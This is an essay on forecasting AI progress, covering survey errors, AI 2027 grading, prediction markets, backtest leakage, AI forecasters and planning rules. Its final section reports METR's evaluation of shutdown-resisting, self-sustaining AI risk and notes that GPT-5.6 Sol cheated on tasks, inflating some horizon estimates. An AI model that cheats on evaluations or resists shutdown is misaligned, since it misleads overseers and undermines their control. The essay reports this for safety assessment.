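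The longest published 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median, and the increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of the rise that experts had expected over more than eight months.

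Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so panelists could have known that it existed and that METR's figure didn't yet include it. They could have allowed for the missing result without knowing what it would be. If the experts had seen 3.1 hours and expected the same proportional growth, they would have forecast about 7 hours.

Besides starting from an old figure, the experts also expected slower growth than METR's estimate implied. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year means doubling every 216 days, while METR estimated that recent 50% horizons were doubling every 131 days. At METR's pace, even the old 1.5 hours would have grown to 5.8 by the end of the year. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, such as the shortage of long tasks in METR's tests, but a forecaster who continued the trend would have been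 less surprised in May.

The panel's longer forecast implied an even greater slowdown. The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that is 1.2 doublings in three or four years, so each doubling would take more than two years. This pace is only approximate, because the medians for the two questions may come from different experts. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. A newer starting figure would have helped most with the forecast for December 2026, since by 2030 the assumed growth rate matters far more than the starting figure.

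The panel's other forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of them with results up to October. Todd had joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most members, but predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

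Todd attributes the FrontierMath miss partly to thinking in percentage points. Early on an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a 2-point rise and predicts another 2-point rise will quickly end up too low. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. A newer score alone would not correct the first mistake, which was one of reasoning, but more recent data helped with the second because each new model made the faster trend easier to recognize.

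The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had much more recent information than the surveyed researchers, had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The best scores available in 2024 and 2025 came from problems with known answers, so forecasters had to guess how far success on those would carry over to unsolved problems.

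### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, ending with systems far more capable than people. Many of its predictions have dates and numbers, so the AI Futures Project can compare the pace of events with the pace it described.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, where 50% would mean they were taking twice as long. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins about 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, this stage would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in late 2027, and finish in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected the real dates to be somewhat later because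 it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category, such as benchmarks or revenue. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted.

The individual results resemble those of the AI Digest survey. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error.

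A revised starting figure also lowered the scenario's grade. The scenario predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, but its authors later concluded that they had overestimated the speedup at the time of publication. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original figure for the start of the year. Progress during the year looked very slow partly because that original figure was too high.

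Todd reports that the authors later raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some of the older predictions by then, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show how much AI progress sped up. Revenue moved further ahead of the scenario, which has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

People still disagree about whether events are ahead of the scenario because they trust different measures, so newer figures for every measure would not settle the matter. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's findings inside Anthropic that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, but information from inside the company changed their view when public scores had not. Naam thinks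 the scenario greatly overstates what AI can do, judging by the length of the real research tasks AI completes at OpenAI.

Grading by pace shows how far off a forecast was. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, counts 53% of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as correct, but a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. The percentage correct also depends on how bold the predictions were.

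### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The forecasts are for the end of December, so most can't be scored yet.

Some of Cotra's forecasts for the same year are easier to check. In January, Cotra predicted an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169 by the end of 2026. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly continued the trend. By September the record was 162.5, and Epoch AI's trend line reached 170 at the end of the year. The forecast of a 24-hour time horizon fared much worse. By March, Cotra was guessing that models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if time horizons that long could be measured.

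Cotra also made forecasts about five pairs of specific tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and a 20% chance for the harder one. Cotra reviewed these forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) and found that AI had clearly managed two of the five easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game at about a ten-year-old's level and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple two-hour visual novel. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not a well-written paper, but it was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

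Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, based partly on how early some successes came and how close others seemed. The counts alone don't show this. The original probabilities implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December, and three easier and one harder by mid-August would be consistent with that. Cotra chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI too.

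Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, up from $30.5 billion a year earlier. (This is a 3.6-fold rise, though Cotra described it as fivefold.) OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July, so the forecast is almost certainly too low. This time the starting figure was only weeks old, so nearly all of the error comes from the growth rate.

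Even the companies underestimated their growth, though they had the newest figures. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for 4 times at most. Growth of 4 times would take Anthropic from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $36 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic announced more than $30 billion in early April, according to MarketScale's *The 2026 Forbes AI 50 reveals a $305.6 billion private market*. Budgets tend to be cautious, so they may not show what the companies privately thought was most likely.

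Recent data could even have led forecasters to expect slower growth just before growth sped up. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025, to 7-fold a year. At that rate, $9 billion would have become about $15 billion by early April, half of what Anthropic then announced. The longer trend of tenfold growth gives only $16 billion, so choosing between the two would have made little difference. A forecast based on either trend would have missed the sudden increase in early 2026.

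Sums of company revenue also mix different accounting methods, a problem that newer figures can't fix. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If Anthropic's part of the total grows, the total rises faster than it would if both companies used OpenAI's method.

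### Betting on the same measures

Prediction markets let people buy and sell bets on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. Participants can respond to news within minutes, so outdated starting figures should affect a market less than a survey. But many markets on AI measures are small, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet.

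Metaculus doesn't involve betting, but it also lets people revise their forecasts. Its users answered the AI Digest questions. When seven people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), their median was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's $16 billion. A later Metaculus estimate, from 13 forecasters, was $29.9 billion, close to the outcome. New revenue reports during 2025 probably explain much of the change. A company that had to set its budget in December 2024 could only have used an estimate like the first one.

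Time horizon forecasts on Manifold, where people bet with play money, were also too low. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by the end of that month. Before METR listed Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the market's 32 traders gave that range only a 21% chance. Earlier, when the market had 26 traders, the implied chance was 15%.

The market's description may have made long horizons look less likely than they were. It begins with GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. From there, a model could reach 16 hours by the end of August 2026 only if horizons doubled every 4.5 months. In January, METR published a revised horizon for GPT-5 of 3 hours 34 minutes. Because the market used METR's main published figure, a doubling time of 5.8 months was then enough, but the description still showed the old horizon. At METR's own estimated doubling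 time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown from the revised figure to about 27 hours by the same date. Traders gave that result a chance of 5% or less.

Traders did better on the measure that the expert panel had forecast. In Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, they gave an 86% chance that a model would reach a 3-hour horizon at 80% reliability during 2026, and METR reported a 3.1-hour result in May. The two forecasts are hard to compare directly because the panel gave medians, not a probability for 3 hours, but both groups thought a model was more likely than not to reach that horizon.

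Some forecasters foresaw that the test might fail. A comment on the August market describes an informal poll of METR staff about the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, but only about a 60% chance that METR would still be publishing a comparable number. These averages are rough because only ten to twelve people answered, though the staff knew better than most traders how few long tasks METR had.

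The organizers of the 2026 AI Digest survey tried to prepare for this problem. One of their questions asks for the doubling time that best fits METR's data at the end of the year. If METR replaces its tests with a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the answer will be based on the new version. METR extended its tests in November, so the organizers will have to judge whether the new version is comparable enough to count. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies the question, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months.

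## Testing a forecast using only what was known at the time

Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 waited about a year for their results. Researchers comparing several forecasting methods rarely wait that long. Instead, they run a backtest, applying each method to past data and comparing its output with what followed. The main danger is look-ahead leakage, the use of information that nobody had on the simulated decision date. It can make a method look much more accurate than it would have been in practice.

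### Three kinds of test

In a current-table backtest, the researcher fits a curve to the early rows of today's table and predicts the later rows. A vintage backtest uses the table as it stood on each simulated date, before later revisions. In the slowest test, the researcher registers a forecast by putting it on record before the outcome, then waits.

METR's revised time horizons show how much the choice can matter. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well someone in September 2025 could have forecast the best horizon of February 2026. In today's table, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, that becomes 9.3 hours by 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. But in September 2025 METR's figure for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, and with the old version's doubling time of 165 days, the forecast would have been 4.9 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is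 12 hours, so the method looks too low by a factor of 1.3 with the current figures and 2.4 with the old ones. Both doubling times date from January 2026, so even the second forecast isn't exactly what someone could have made in September. Some of the larger miss comes from comparing a forecast based on version 1.0 with a result from version 1.1.

| Test | Figures used | What a good result shows |
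|---|---|---|
| Current-table backtest | Today's versions of old figures | The method fits past progress as researchers measure it now |
| Vintage backtest | The versions available on each simulated date | The method would have coped with late and faulty data |
| Registered forecast | Everything available on the day | The forecaster did well without knowing the outcome |

Even a backtest that uses only the data available at the time involves some hindsight, because the researcher chooses the method and the data series today. Registering forecasts before the outcomes are known rules this out, but it produces few results, and they arrive slowly.

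### The publication-date rule

An expanding-window test simulates one decision after another, with more data each time. To keep later information out, a researcher can run it as follows:

1. Write down the method, the quantity to forecast, the forecast distance and the measure of error. Specify which version of the outcome will count.
2. Choose the first simulated decision date, v. The series should have at least four or five published figures by then.
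3. Collect the figures whose publication date is v or earlier, in the version that stood on v. Ignore the models' release dates at this step.
4. Fit the whole method to these figures, including any index or general score it relies on. Release dates can now serve as the time axis.
5. Record the forecast, and next to it a simple one, such as no change.
6. Move v forward and repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are no more outcomes to check.
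7. Calculate the root mean square error of each method.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because most tables of AI results list a model's release date but not the date its score was published. METR published Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon 77 days after the model's release. A backtest that uses release dates would include that figure in a forecast made on 1 December 2025, nine weeks before it was published. If nobody recorded the publication date, the date of the oldest web archive copy showing the figure is a safe substitute, since the figure must have been published by then.

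### Backtests of capability trends

Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method, including their principal component, only to models released before the period they were predicting. But they took the scores from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights, and many of those scores did not exist when the models were released. The AI company Hugging Face launched version 2 on 26 June 2024, the date on Fourrier's *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (2024). According to the release dates in Pimpale and colleagues' appendix, 29 of their 38 models were already out by then. Llama 2, for example, came out in July 2023, eleven months before it could have had a version 2 score.

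If the models are split into four groups of about equal size, the first three contain only models older than the leaderboard. The publication-date rule would allow no simulated decision before the leaderboard's launch, leaving nine models to predict, all released within about three months. Only one of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, beat every earlier model in the sample on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and one new record is far too little to rank six methods.

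Hugging Face ran old and new models on the same questions with the same software, so the backtest is useful for checking whether the S-curve that links general ability to benchmark scores also holds for newer models. It can't show how large a forecaster's errors would have been at the time. Pimpale and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months. Their registered forecasts for January 2026 were made about a year ahead, and their errors were nearly twice as large as those in the backtest, though on different benchmarks.

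Epoch AI used a current-table backtest to compare its eight growth curves. For time horizons, the first simulated date is in January 2024, but METR published its first horizons in March 2025, so a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no series to extend. The version that Epoch AI used came out in January 2026.

New results can change old models' ECI scores, so keeping only the early models doesn't remove the later information. A researcher would have to re-estimate the index for each simulated date, always anchoring it to the same benchmark. The computation takes only a few seconds, but someone first has to find out when each of the underlying scores appeared. Ho and colleagues' simulated forecast from September 2024 came out slightly too low.

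Leakage probably distorts the ranking of Epoch AI's eight curves less than it distorts the size of their errors, since the same later data leaked into all of them. The separate trend for reasoning models is the exception, as noted earlier.

The choice of benchmarks also depends on hindsight. Epoch AI needs benchmarks that span many generations of models, and it describes their scarcity as the main limit on its analysis. Models solve many benchmarks too quickly to produce a long series of scores, and a forecaster can't know in advance which benchmarks will last. Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that it replaced its first set of benchmarks because models had reached human scores on several, some models had probably trained on the questions, and some tests contained errors. A forecaster in 2023 would most likely have predicted scores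 on that first set. Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods on the six replacements, which Hugging Face had chosen partly because they were still hard for models.

The tests also overlap because there are so few frontier models. When a researcher adds one model at a time and forecasts six months ahead, a single jump in the record affects several forecasts in a row, so ten such forecasts provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

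### An audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of whether the public data could support such a forecast. It covers 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose systems that seemed useful for linking training compute to capability, so the sample isn't exhaustive.

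Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and none of those eight is from 2026. An expanding-window test that started with four or five of the seven systems would leave only two or three to predict. Forecasters who use release dates instead of compute don't need the missing estimates, but they can't tell whether compute or something else caused the progress.

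Costa also compared METR's two versions using seven systems that have a horizon in both. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rise 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one model's horizon was four times another's in the old version, it would be about 5.3 times the other's in the new one (4^1.206). A researcher therefore can't convert old figures by multiplying them all by the same number. Seven systems are too few to measure the slope well, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems.

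Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's version 1.1. If METR's tasks are misleading, all 52 results may share the error, and so may any backtests that use them.

### When the forecaster is an AI system

AI systems can now make forecasts, and researchers can test them on thousands of past questions in hours, but a system's training data may include the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and several less obvious ways answers can leak.

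A developer's published knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, is only a rough guide. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described the two men's meeting of 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data ran past October, because the press was already discussing a possible visit that month. The researchers suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the events in the test questions, or using only events after the model's release.

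Telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a 2026 paper on detecting when such information leaks into forecasts, attributes this to models' inability to judge reliably which of their knowledge is too recent.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem before 2030. Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2030, so the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Writing questions from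 later news reports creates a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such dataset, even simple programs could correctly guess over 80% of the yes-or-no answers.

Many forecasting systems search the web, and search engines' date filters often let through information from after the cutoff date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and an old article may have new headlines beside it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

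The effect on accuracy was large. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasting model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it.

An AI system can also score well by copying human forecasts. In May 2023, people on the prediction market Manifold began betting on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that found their odds could match human forecasters without forecasting anything itself.

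### Frozen archives

To prevent leaks through search, researchers save web pages in advance and let the AI system search only those. FutureSearch (2026), a company that sells AI forecasts, has built such a test with 2,386 resolved questions. According to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), each question has its own cutoff date, which the server enforces regardless of what the AI system requests. *FutureSim* (2026) uses an archive of 7.36 million news articles and releases new ones daily over 88 simulated days, so the system can revise its forecasts as news arrives.

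Archives reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. FutureSearch's system sends each query to a live search engine and then removes every page that isn't in the archive. The order of the results may therefore still reflect what became important later, one of the leaks that Paleka and colleagues describe. The audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had already passed a filter. If those 137 were spread evenly, a system that read 50 filtered results would see at least one of them about half the time. Many of the later facts would have nothing to do with the question.

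An archive also can't remove what a model learned in training. Newer models have later training cutoffs, so a set of questions becomes unusable within a year or two. Researchers who collect pages while the questions are still open must plan each new set in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids this planning by using an independent news archive, from which researchers can build a set for any past date it covers.

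FutureSearch's best single model, Claude Opus 5, has a training cutoff of May 2026, and the questions date from late April and May. To check whether the model had learned the outcomes in training, the company asked it about five hard-to-guess events from May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got all five wrong. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. Both results are fairly good evidence that it hadn't learned the outcomes, though the company ran the checks itself.

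Researchers can also use a model's errors to estimate the effect of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares errors on questions that resolved before the training cutoff with errors on questions that resolved after it, and adjusts for difficulty using human forecasts from the time. The adjustment has to account for the model legitimately having more information about periods close to its cutoff.

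*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for financial forecasts and added live questions. In most comparisons, models scored higher on events before their cutoff than on later ones. Controlling search results more strictly brought backtest scores closer to live scores. This suggests that a careful backtest on events after the cutoff is a reasonable stand-in for a live test, at least in finance.

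### Live tournaments

In a live tournament nobody knows the answers yet, so leakage is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts of unresolved events with those of superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

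The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human skill measured at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

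About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, by August, 442 entrants had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high score on these questions may therefore mainly reflect a system's ability to judge when to keep the market's estimate.

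Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems compete with people, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered at most the next four months. The blog Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten every AI system in earlier seasons, and in February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

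AI systems are therefore about as good as very skilled people at forecasting events a few months away, but it is unclear whether they are better than the best human forecasters. Tournaments with a few hundred questions can't show which of two closely matched forecasters is better. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch led one rival by 0.010 on a scale like the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. On 300 questions, the margin of error would be about 0.007.

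### Questions about AI itself

Skill at general forecasting may not carry over to forecasting AI progress. Metaculus's live benchmark covers AI, among other subjects, and the cup had a question about limits on data centers, but neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench appears to publish a separate score for forecasts of AI capability or adoption.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific progress in general, using questions based on 4,760 advances. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The model dated advances 9.5 months too late on average. Part of that error comes from the choice of questions, because every advance it was asked to date had happened by March 2026. A well-calibrated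 forecaster would also be late on average for such a sample, because it would allow for the chance that research takes longer.

Real-time forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution that September. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated underestimates are more worrying, but AI's abilities tend to improve together, so many low forecasts may reflect a single mistake. That mistake could be starting from how often something happened in the past, which works well in most fields but poorly when progress keeps speeding up.

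A live test of adoption forecasts would be easy to set up, and BTOS alone would give about 26 outcomes a year. Forecasting the next figure would test little because sampling error hides the change from one survey to the next, so forecasting six months ahead would be a better test.

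## Making decisions before the outcome is known

A forecast of AI progress usually comes as a range, but a government or laboratory has to settle on one plan. Planning for the middle of the range is rarely the best choice, because underestimating progress and overestimating it seldom do equal harm.

### Planning for unequal costs

Suppose an agency prepares for AI of level q, and the actual level turns out to be Y. If Y is above q, the agency has acted too late, and each unit of the gap costs c₁. If Y is below q, it has acted too early, and each unit costs c₂. Raising q slightly saves c₁ in the first case and wastes c₂ in the second, so the agency should keep raising it until the two balance:

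c₁ × P(Y > q) = c₂ × P(Y ≤ q), which gives P(Y ≤ q) = c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

The best plan is to prepare for a quantile of the forecast level of AI capability or adoption. That quantile is the cost of acting too late divided by the sum of the costs of acting too late and too early. If the two costs are equal, it is the median. If acting too late costs nine times as much as acting too early, it is 9/(9 + 1), the 90th percentile. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one.

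In January, for example, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, the 90th percentile is about 52 hours. If the penalty is 9 for each doubling by which the actual horizon exceeds the plan and 1 for each doubling by which it falls short, the expected penalty is 3.5 when planning for 24 hours and 1.5 when planning for 52 hours.

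The rule works only if the forecast's spread is accurate. By March, Cotra was guessing that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, and the curve fitted to the January forecast gives that only about a 1% chance. An agency that had followed the 9-to-1 rule would have done better than one that planned for the median, but it might still have prepared for only half the eventual horizon. The problem gets worse as the costs become more unequal. At 99 to 1, the agency needs the 99th percentile, and there are too few past forecasts to show whether anyone can estimate it.

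When the forecast is the date AI will reach some level, an agency that wants to be ready in time should use a low quantile rather than a high one. If being late is nine times as bad as being equally early, the agency should prepare for the 10th percentile date, which has only a 10% chance of being too late.

### Starting early enough

An agency also needs to know when to begin. Suppose a capability doubles every d months, its measurement takes L months to appear, and preparation takes P months. When a figure is published, the real level is already 2^(L/d) times as high, and it will grow by another factor of 2^(P/d) before the agency is ready. The agency must therefore start when the published figure reaches

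2^(−(L+P)/d)

of the dangerous level. The table takes L as two months and P as six, and assumes for illustration that a 40-hour time horizon is dangerous.

| Doubling time | Share of the dangerous level | Published time horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21% | 8.6 hours |
| 4.3 months | 28% | 11 hours |
| 7 months | 45% | 18 hours |

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months, and later estimated 4.3 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

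An agency that still assumed a seven-month doubling time while horizons doubled every 3.6 months would wait for a published horizon of 18 hours before starting to prepare. The real horizon would pass 40 hours about two months after that figure came out, and the agency would finish preparing nearly four months too late, with the horizon at about 84 hours. It might also miss the signal, because 18 hours is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

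The agency could also prepare too early. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't keep expanding so quickly. If the agency assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and it returns to seven, the agency will be ready 7.6 months too early. If each month late does 9 units of harm and each month early does 1, being late does 35 units of harm and being early does 7.6. Starting earlier then has the lower expected harm whenever the faster pace has more than an 18% chance of continuing.

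L also varies. METR skips some models, so an agency that waits for a new number could wait indefinitely. It also needs a rule for when no new number is published, such as projecting the last figure forward at the assumed growth rate and acting when the projection reaches the dangerous level.

### The cost of false alarms

Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. If missing a danger is nine times as harmful as preparing unnecessarily, acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, acting and waiting would be equally harmful on average, even though nine alarms in ten would be false. False alarms can also make people ignore later ones, a harm that the 9-to-1 ratio leaves out.

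Reacting to very short trends would make such alarms common. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the possibility that the jump to Claude Mythos Preview meant horizons were now doubling every month. They would then exceed 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026, which the paper calls unlikely but not impossible. With a doubling time of one month, the trigger for a danger expected at a 40-hour horizon falls to 0.4% of that horizon, or nine minutes. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1 already had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the alarm would have gone off more than a year before Mythos Preview existed.

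Dividing the preparation into steps can reduce its cost. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a two-month measurement lag, a step that takes one month can wait until the published figure reaches 56% of the dangerous level, while a step that takes a year must begin at 7%. Agencies should therefore look for cheap ways to begin the slowest work, such as designing a secure facility or recruiting a few specialists, and postpone whatever they can finish quickly.

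### METR's six-month bound

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, so METR tried to estimate the most capable model OpenAI might build over the next six months. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire the resources to run independently and keep people from shutting it down.

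METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for a new OpenAI model, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was on trend. To project the horizon forward, METR resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most calculations of this kind would stay below 20 hours.

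That percentile suits a planner for whom acting too late is 39 times as bad as acting too early (0.975/0.025), although METR did not choose it on that basis. The result is less extreme than it sounds, since a starting value of 2 hours 42 minutes, with the 60-day head start, reaches about 9 hours by mid-April if it doubles every four months, the rate METR had found for recent models.

METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the six months was very low if trends held. It argued that even at the 20-hour ceiling, agents would fail about half the time on tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and that the tasks they could complete 80% of the time would probably be about a quarter as long. Making researchers ten times as fast would require almost complete automation, because in some areas checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed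 to write it. Agents also tended to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

The condition matters because METR could not rule out a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including confidential information behind the 20-hour ceiling. The ceiling was higher than METR could be sure of measuring with its tasks. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task would have scored about 10 hours.

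| Model | Developer and date | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |

By these point estimates, OpenAI's models stayed below the bound, but the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours by counting them as failures, its usual practice. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. In November, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only slightly, to 3 hours 50 minutes. By June, the scoring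 choice could determine whether the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was just below the bound or far above it.

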